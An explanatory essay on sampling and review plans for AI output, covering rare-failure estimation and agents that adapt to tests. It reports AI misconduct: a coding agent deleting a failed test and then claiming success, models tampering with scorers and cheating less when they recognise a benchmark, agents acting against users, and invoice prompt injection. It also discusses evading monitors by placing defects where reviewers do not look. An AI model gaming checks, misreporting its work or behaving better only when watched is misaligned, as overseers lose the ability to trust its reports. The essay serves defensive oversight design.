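Engineers met this problem long before language models. A common target for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing by testing that a system meets this target takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running day and night. Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing can't establish failure rates this low. Running several separately written programs doesn't avoid the problem, because showing that they fail independently also takes too much testing.

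Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose someone with no idea of a program's failure rate treats all rates as equally likely, and the program then runs for *t* hours without failing. For her, the probability that it survives another *u* hours is *t*/(*t* + *u*). A year without failures therefore gives her only even odds of a second one.

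*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same statistics to driverless cars. The US had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. Driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour, 100 cars would need about 12.5 years. If their software changed during those years, the earlier miles might no longer count.

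### What a clean safety test can prove

Kaur calculates how much a clean test result should change someone's mind about an AI model. The calculation compares the hypothesis that the model gives harmful answers at an elevated rate with the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate, since safety reports most often claim a 50% improvement. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the test result under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the lower rate. Multiplying the prior odds of the elevated rate over the lower one by this ratio gives the new odds.

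AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the elevated rate of harmful answers is 1 in 1,000 and the alternative is 1 in 2,000, a test with no harmful answers has a likelihood ratio of (0.999/0.9995)^520, or 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should then give the elevated rate a 44% probability. The table gives the results for other rates and for a test with one harmful answer.

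| Elevated rate | Its probability after a clean test | Its probability after one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% | 66% |

A test that finds no harmful answers is strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 100 but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. In the top row, even finding only one harmful answer is evidence against the elevated rate, which would produce about five.

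The evidence a decision-maker needs depends on the stakes. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds and judges that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01. Reaching it takes 915 clean prompts if the elevated rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items.

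Kaur also derives a rate below which no benchmark of feasible size can certify safety. If the largest feasible test has *N* independent prompts and the required likelihood ratio is *τ*, that rate is about −2 ln *τ*/*N*. With 100,000 prompts, a test cannot even halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 1 in 72,000. The limit of 100,000 is an assumption, and a laboratory with automated tests might exceed it. But using ten times as many prompts lowers the minimum rate only tenfold, and the prompts must be independent rather than variations on a few templates.

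A skilled attacker may provide more evidence than a long list of prompts. Suppose an expert's campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. At an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would give a ratio of only 0.67. Kaur made up these success rates as an illustration. A laboratory can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by attacking a model known to be unsafe, but few report having done so. It also has to count the whole campaign as one trial, even if the expert sent 100 messages, because each message built on the replies to earlier ones.

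### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate how often rare failures will happen before any occur. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a model's answers to the same query vary, so each query has its own probability of producing a bad one. Even if no test query has produced a bad answer, some are more likely to than others, and the pattern among the riskiest may indicate what risks a larger set of queries would contain.

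Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in 10^6 chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, with ten times as many queries. In the relationship that Jones and colleagues found, each further tenfold increase in queries reduces the exponent by about the same proportion. The forecast is then about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and about 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000.

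They fitted this relationship to the ten riskiest queries in each test set and tested it on Claude models using requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

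The forecast depends heavily on ten data points, and it assumes the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in use. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may tailor their queries to the model, which would break that assumption. They also mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because they could calculate it without sampling. A smaller experiment with sampled answers also gave accurate forecasts.

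### Making failures more common, then correcting for it

With *importance sampling*, researchers sample from a modified model that fails more often and give each failure a smaller weight. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the real model and 1 in 10 under the modified one. Each time it appears, it counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. In 500 samples from the modified model, it appears about 50 times, which adds up to 0.05 failures, or a rate of 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the real model, the researchers would have a 95% chance of never seeing the harmful answer.

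In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made models less safe by shifting their internal activations away from refusal. Their estimates of tail risk for 313 harmful requests generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave its single most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary sampling, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. An AI judge graded the answers, and a judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would by itself flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests. But only 17.9% of the requests had a flagged answer from another model, Olmo-3-7B, so the judge's false alarm rate on that model's answers was probably no higher than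 about 1 in 50,000. Unless the judge was much less reliable on Llama's answers, most of the requests in the 74% did produce a harmful answer.

Angell and colleagues estimated that the model Phi-4 would answer one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes harmfully about once in a million tries. For the riskiest of 25 rewordings, they estimated 19%. A precise estimate for one wording therefore doesn't reliably predict how often the model will answer harmfully when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

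In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrained a copy of the model to produce the rare event, with a penalty for straying too far from the original. They tested the method mainly on whether a particular word or word fragment appears in a text, because they could calculate the true probability separately. For such events with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, the method needed on average over 800 times less computing than ordinary sampling, including the computing used to train the copy. With 128 samples from a copy of GPT-2, a small older model, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability.

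The advantage shrank for more complicated events. When three given words had to appear in any order, the largest saving was elevenfold, and ordinary sampling was more efficient for the more common combinations. Importance sampling can also produce an estimate that is dangerously low, because the samples will usually miss any kind of failure that occurs in the real model but rarely in the modified one. Yang and colleagues concede that this can't be ruled out from the observed weights.

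### Splitting promising cases

*Splitting* methods leave the model unchanged and spend more effort on answers that seem headed for failure. Liu and colleagues pause a batch of half-written answers at intervals, copy the suspicious ones and drop some of the others. If they make four copies of an answer, each carries a quarter of the original's weight, so the final estimate is right on average no matter how well they choose which answers to copy.

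The choice of guidance affects precision. In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. With the best guidance, drawn partly from the model's internal activations, splitting needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling. With a toxicity score alone, it needed more than twice as many, probably because the first few words of a story rarely show whether it will become toxic. One advantage of splitting over importance sampling is that researchers can reuse the samples if they later widen the definition of a harmful answer.

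Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. If a case has to pass nine thresholds and one in ten of the remaining cases passes each, the overall probability is one in a billion, but each step is easy to measure. They worked with the internal activations of very small models and estimated how often a random input would make a given word fragment the model's top choice. This requires an assumption about how activations are distributed, and where the assumption fitted badly, some estimates were far too low. An older method that tends to overestimate did better when they penalized underestimates heavily. A safety reviewer might reasonably prefer the older method, since a false sense of security usually does more harm than an unnecessary investigation.

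*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly cuts off a finished text partway through, has the model rewrite the rest, and keeps changes in a way that favors unusual texts. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their own events, it found none with a probability below about 1 in 100,000.

These experiments are encouraging, but the largest savings were on artificial events in small models. Importance sampling and the best splitting methods also require access to the model's internals, which outside reviewers often lack.

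### An agent that behaves better under test

All of these calculations estimate how often a model fails under test conditions, but a strategic agent may fail far more often in use.

Suppose an agent fails on 1% of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 99% of tests. It then fails about 1 in 10,000 tests. A reviewer who runs 300 tests, which would normally be enough to rule out a 1% failure rate, has a 97% chance of seeing no failures. She would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and if the agent recognized every test, no number of tests would reveal a failure.

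More tests may not help even if the agent is less thorough. Suppose an unsafe model has a 90% chance of deciding to behave well throughout an evaluation. Then it produces a clean result at least 90% of the time, whether the evaluation has 500 prompts or five million. The likelihood ratio for a clean result can't fall below 0.9, so a reviewer who started from even odds should still think there is at least a 47% chance that the model is unsafe. Kaur makes the general point that when all the answers depend on one such decision, the reviewer can't learn more from them than from the decision itself.

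Methods for estimating rare events have the same problem. Importance sampling can show that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given prompt, but if the prompt looks like a test, the estimate applies only to prompts that look like tests.

Unpredictable random checks of real outputs measure the failure rate in use, but ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million checks without a failure. They also reveal little about an agent that behaves well on every ordinary task and waits for the one occasion when a failure would do the most damage.

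## Choosing a framing for the review of AI output

A company that uses an AI model usually can't tell from the defects alone whether the model adapts to the company's checks. But it can find out how developers train the model, what information the model receives, who sends in the work and what effects the outputs can have. Asking four questions about these facts helps a great deal in choosing a check.

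1. *Do review results feed back into training, selection or prompts?* If they do, the defects that remain may be the ones reviewers miss, even if the model knows nothing about the review. The company then needs some checks that play no part in training or selection.
2. *Can the model tell checked work from unchecked work?* If it can, results from the checked work may not apply to the rest. The company should make the two look alike, and draw its sample only after the work is finished.
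3. *Can someone who supplies inputs gain from a defect?* That person may adapt to the checks even if the model never does.
4. *Can one failure do irreversible harm?* If so, someone has to check every such output before it takes effect, whatever causes the defects.

If all four answers are no, the company can use ordinary acceptance sampling. The table applies the questions to three systems.

| | Frozen document classifier | Coding agent trained on review outcomes | Agent that can move money |
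|---|---|---|---|
| Do results feed back? | Only if someone rewrites the prompt | Yes | Depends on the company |
| Can the model tell what is checked? | Hardly | Often | Sometimes |
| Can a supplier of inputs gain? | Whoever collects the documents might | Occasionally | Yes |
| Can one failure do irreversible harm? | Rarely | Sometimes, for example by deleting data | Yes |

### A frozen document classifier

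In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over *responsive* documents, meaning those that the other side's requests cover. A large company may have millions of documents to search, so lawyers often use software to select which ones to read. If nobody changes the software during the search, its mistakes are much like the defective parts a machine produces, and the lawyers can estimate them by random sampling.

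A federal court in Illinois set out a method for checking a document review in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). The side handing over documents draws 500 at random from those it marked responsive, 500 from those a person read and marked non-responsive, and 2,000 from those the software excluded. An expert then judges all 3,000 without knowing which group a document came from or how anyone had marked it. From the results, the lawyers estimate *recall*, the share of all responsive documents that the search found. The court considered 70% to 80% consistent with a good review, but also wanted to know how important the missed documents were.

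Some lawyers sample only the documents that the software excluded, which can make a search look far better than it was. Douglas Forrest, a consultant who has advised plaintiffs' lawyers, gives an example in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. Reviewers mark 250,000 documents as responsive and 750,000 as non-responsive, and the software excludes 4 million more. An expert samples 2,000 of the excluded documents and finds 40 responsive ones, which implies 80,000 in that group. If the reviewers made no mistakes, recall would be 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. But the expert also samples 500 documents from each group the reviewers marked, and finds that only 450 of those marked responsive are responsive, as are 200 of those marked non-responsive. The search therefore found about 225,000 of 605,000 responsive documents, or 37%.

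The law firm Redgrave compared two ways of searching 45,004 documents from a public archive about opioids. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that a generative AI tool found 88% of the responsive documents, while 24 people using older software found 64%. The older software had reported 100% recall because a sample of the documents it excluded contained nothing responsive. Forrest explains that the reviewers had read the missing documents and marked them wrongly. They presumably had no reason to hide anything in a public archive, so these errors look accidental.

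People are also poor judges of how many such mistakes they make. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1985 experiment in which experienced lawyers believed their keyword searches were finding at least 75% of the responsive documents, when they were finding about 20%. Reviewers can therefore miss about 80% of the relevant documents without anyone trying to get around a check.

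The classifier stops being a fixed source of errors if lawyers keep rewriting its prompt until it does well on a test sample. Ahmadia and colleagues advise keeping the final sample separate from any data used to tune the model, and warn that a new prompt, model or kind of document may require a new test. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software, but this advice makes such software harder to approve.

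The people who run the search may have a motive to miss things, even though the software has none. A defendant could leave a damaging email out of the collection. The Illinois court's method assumes that the collection is complete, so even a perfect sample from it would not reveal the omission. Lawyers therefore have to allow for strategic choices in how the documents were collected, even if they treat the classifier's errors as random.

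### A coding agent trained on review outcomes

If developers reward a coding agent whenever reviewers approve its work, they also reward anything that makes bad work look finished. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. One agent, assigned to convert a set of tests, deleted one it had failed to convert, noted the deletion in its reasoning, and then told the user that the tests were converted.

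A reviewer who read only the agent's summary would have approved this work. That doesn't show the agent was responding to the review, since it might have written the same summary if no one were reviewing it. But if developers train on that approval, they make such summaries more common.

Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security startup Gray Swan tests agents in 25 scenarios and counts the runs in which they cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, puts the rate at 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. The figures for single models are imprecise because each variant was run only five times. For example, the 4.1% rate for Claude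 Opus 5.5 has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

A company could reduce its defects more by choosing a different model than by improving its sampling plan. But the cheating rates don't show which models adapt to checks. A model that cheats in most of its test runs evidently isn't behaving well just for the test, but one that rarely cheats may be honest or may recognize the scenarios.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its own capability evaluations. CyberScoop reports that more capable models weren't more likely to cheat and that the researchers suspect training methods are responsible. If they are right, a company should consider how developers trained a model before considering how capable it is.

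Telling models not to cheat helps, but it can also change how they cheat. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), most models cheated much less on hacking tasks when given stricter warnings, though a few cheated more. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure, so a reviewer who looked only for web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

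### Models that behave differently when they recognize a test

Earlier experiments found that language models adapted only weakly to a checking rule unless someone spelled out the rewards. Results from late 2026 suggest that this may be changing. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Claude models on a task with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. This sentence reduced cheating from 34% to 7% in Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

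This is more direct evidence of adaptation than any cheating rate, because only the sentence differed. But peralice calls the work very tentative. It used one task and a sentence chosen because it seemed most likely to have an effect. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a flawed test that wasn't designed as a trap, and it seemed to exploit weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5 did. A low score on obvious traps may therefore be a poor guide to Fable 5.2's ordinary work.

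Anthropic has reported similar concerns in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

For the later Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal states during automated behavior audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the company judged that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little indication of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction. A choice could be as harmless as adding a caveat. The 43% figure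 is a good reason to doubt that the audits show how the model normally behaves, but nobody can use it to correct the results.

Agents have also acted against their users outside planned tests. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the AI evaluation organization METR, contains 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its task and showed some deception. The list can't be used to calculate how often this happens, because nobody knows how many tasks agents did without incident.

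### An agent that can move money

Suppose an AI agent reads invoices and pays them. A fraudster can send it an invoice with hidden text that tells it to change the account number, an attack called *prompt injection*. Because the fraudster can see which invoices get paid and adjust the next one, the company faces a strategic agent even if its model is honest.

A model that seldom cheats may still be easy to trick. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more often than the leaders in Gray Swan's tests but were among the strongest against prompt injection, according to Faisal. Even a low success rate helps an attacker who can keep trying. In public contests run by Gray Swan, participants broke models' safeguards in about 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts. If every attempt had that chance and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 94%.

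How much the company can leave to sampling depends on the damage the agent can do before anyone corrects it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in *Low Stakes Alignment*, calls a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only the average over a long period matters. In such a situation, a model may do badly for a while when conditions change, but developers can retrain it before the losses become serious. A situation qualifies if the most damage one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions before a correction, is small compared with everything at stake.

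If an agent can refund up to $20 at a time and the company corrects it after every 10,000 decisions, the loss before a correction is at most $200,000, which a large retailer might accept. An agent that can transfer $5 million could lose 25 times as much in a single decision, and correcting the agent afterwards would not bring the money back. The company can reduce the possible loss by capping each payment, or by holding payments for a day so that it can still cancel them.

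Christiano points out that even when stakes are low, things can go badly wrong in thousands of small steps if people can't understand what the AI is doing. Frequent retraining also creates the feedback described in the first of the four questions. A company that corrects its refund agent by training on reviewers' verdicts may teach it to issue bad refunds that reviewers approve.

### An experiment that could decide a case

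A company that is still unsure whether its agent adapts can run an experiment. It randomly assigns each task to appear either likely or unlikely to be reviewed, and keeps everything else the same. For a coding agent, the company might state in the project's settings that a senior engineer reads every change, or that changes go live automatically. Experts then secretly review work from both groups without knowing which is which, and the company compares the defect rates.

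The number of tasks required depends on the size of the effect. If 2% of the work is defective when review seems likely and 4% when it doesn't, the company needs about 1,140 tasks per group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. At 400 reviews a week, reviewing both groups takes almost six weeks. An effect as large as the one peralice found in Fable 5.2 would show up with fewer than 40 tasks per group.

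A clear difference between the work an agent expects to be reviewed and its other work would show that the agent adapts to review, but not that it is deceitful. It might run more tests when it expects a reader, as a conscientious employee might. The distinction hardly matters for the sampling plan, because the reviewed work is better than the rest in either case.

A result of no difference is harder to interpret. The agent may not adapt, may not have believed the settings, or may adapt only when a lot is at stake. The company can check whether the agent noticed the cue by asking it, in separate copies of the tasks, how likely a review is. The company should also keep the results out of training, since the agent could learn from them that work that seems unwatched is also reviewed.

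The experiment can't detect adaptation that doesn't depend on the model recognizing a review. If training has made every summary overconfident, both groups will be equally overconfident. To measure this, developers would have to train two copies of the model, one with the review results and one without, and have an expert who took no part in the training check summaries from both.

### A plan for 400 reviews a week

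Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 outputs a week, of which 50 are irreversible actions such as large payments, and reviewers can examine 400 items. One reasonable plan is to divide the reviews as follows.

| Reviews | What they establish | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 irreversible actions | A person approved each one before it took effect | Defects the reviewer doesn't recognize, and actions that nobody classed as irreversible |
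| 150 random outputs | An upper limit on the defect rate of the other 9,950 | Most rare failures |
| 150 targeted outputs | Many individual defects, and causes that may affect other outputs | The overall defect rate, and defects in work that looks safe |
| 50 planted defects | How often reviewers recognize known kinds of defects | Kinds that nobody thought to plant |

The company should use a fixed rule, such as any payment above $10,000, to decide which actions are irreversible, not the agent's judgment. If 1% of these actions are bad and reviewers recognize 90% of the bad ones, about 26 bad actions will come up in a year and two or three will get through. Where that is too many, the company needs to add a second reviewer or stop letting the agent take those actions.

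If all 150 random outputs are sound, the company can be 95% confident that less than about 2% of the 9,950 are defective, which still allows for almost 200 defective outputs a week. Ahmadia and colleagues use the rule of three to get the same percentage for legal review. If the reviewers find three defects, the best estimate is 2%, with a confidence interval from 0.4% to 5.7%. The company should draw these outputs individually, not in clusters from a few prompts, and only after the agent has finished them.

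Ten clean weeks in a row reduce the limit on the average rate over those weeks to about 0.2%, but that limit does not apply to the eleventh week.

The planted defects show how reliable these limits are. If reviewers catch 45 of the 50, their sensitivity is probably between 78% and 97%. At 78%, the limit from 150 clean random checks rises from 2% to about 2.6%. Someone has to mix the planted items into all the other queues so that reviewers can't tell which items are planted, and remove them before they reach a customer. Reviewers who know that such items exist may also pay closer attention.

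The plan is weak against an agent that causes one serious defect a week in work that looks ordinary and reversible. The random reviews have only a 1.5% chance of including that defect in any given week, and about a 55% chance of catching at least one in a year.

Other systems need a different division of reviews. A frozen classifier takes no irreversible actions, so a company that mainly wants to know the classifier's error rate could use 350 reviews on random documents and rule out rates above about 0.9%. If an agent took 500 irreversible actions a week, 400 reviews wouldn't cover them all, and the company would have to hire more reviewers or let the agent do less.

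### The cost of choosing wrongly

Apart from reviews of irreversible actions and planted defects, the company has 300 reviews to divide between random and targeted checks. As in the earlier risk-score example, suppose there are 100 defects a week, 80 of them among the 1,000 outputs with the highest scores. If the defects are accidental, 300 targeted reviews remove 24 of them on average, while an even split removes 13.5. If each defect costs $100, a company that wrongly suspects its agent loses about $1,050 a week by splitting the reviews evenly.

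Suppose the agent puts all 100 defects in outputs with low scores, and the company wrongly assumes the defects are accidental and targets all 300 reviews at outputs with high scores. It finds nothing and loses $10,000 a week. If customers' complaints reveal the problem after half a year, the total loss is $260,000. If the company instead splits its reviews evenly between targeted and random ones, it has a 78% chance each week of finding at least one defect. If finding one leads it to correct the problem, it loses about $13,000 on average.

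Over half a year, the even split therefore costs $27,300 if the defects are accidental and saves $247,000 if the agent avoids high scores. The split is worthwhile if the company puts the chance of such an agent above 10%. A random floor of 30 reviews costs about $5,500 over the same period and is worthwhile if that chance is above 2.4%. These figures depend on the assumed half-year delay. If customers complained within a week, the company would have much less reason to pay for random checks.

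Too much suspicion causes other problems. If developers never train on review results because they fear the model will learn to fool reviewers, it will keep making mistakes that training could easily correct. Under the 400-review plan, developers can compromise by training on defects from the targeted reviews and using the random reviews only to measure the result. Different people should do the two kinds of review, because the model may learn to exploit the targeted reviewers' blind spots, and random reviewers with the same blind spots would miss the resulting defects.

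The company checks all 50 irreversible actions under either assumption, so they don't affect this calculation. It could still make a mistake by assuming that defects are accidental, if a year of clean payments leads it to stop checking these actions.
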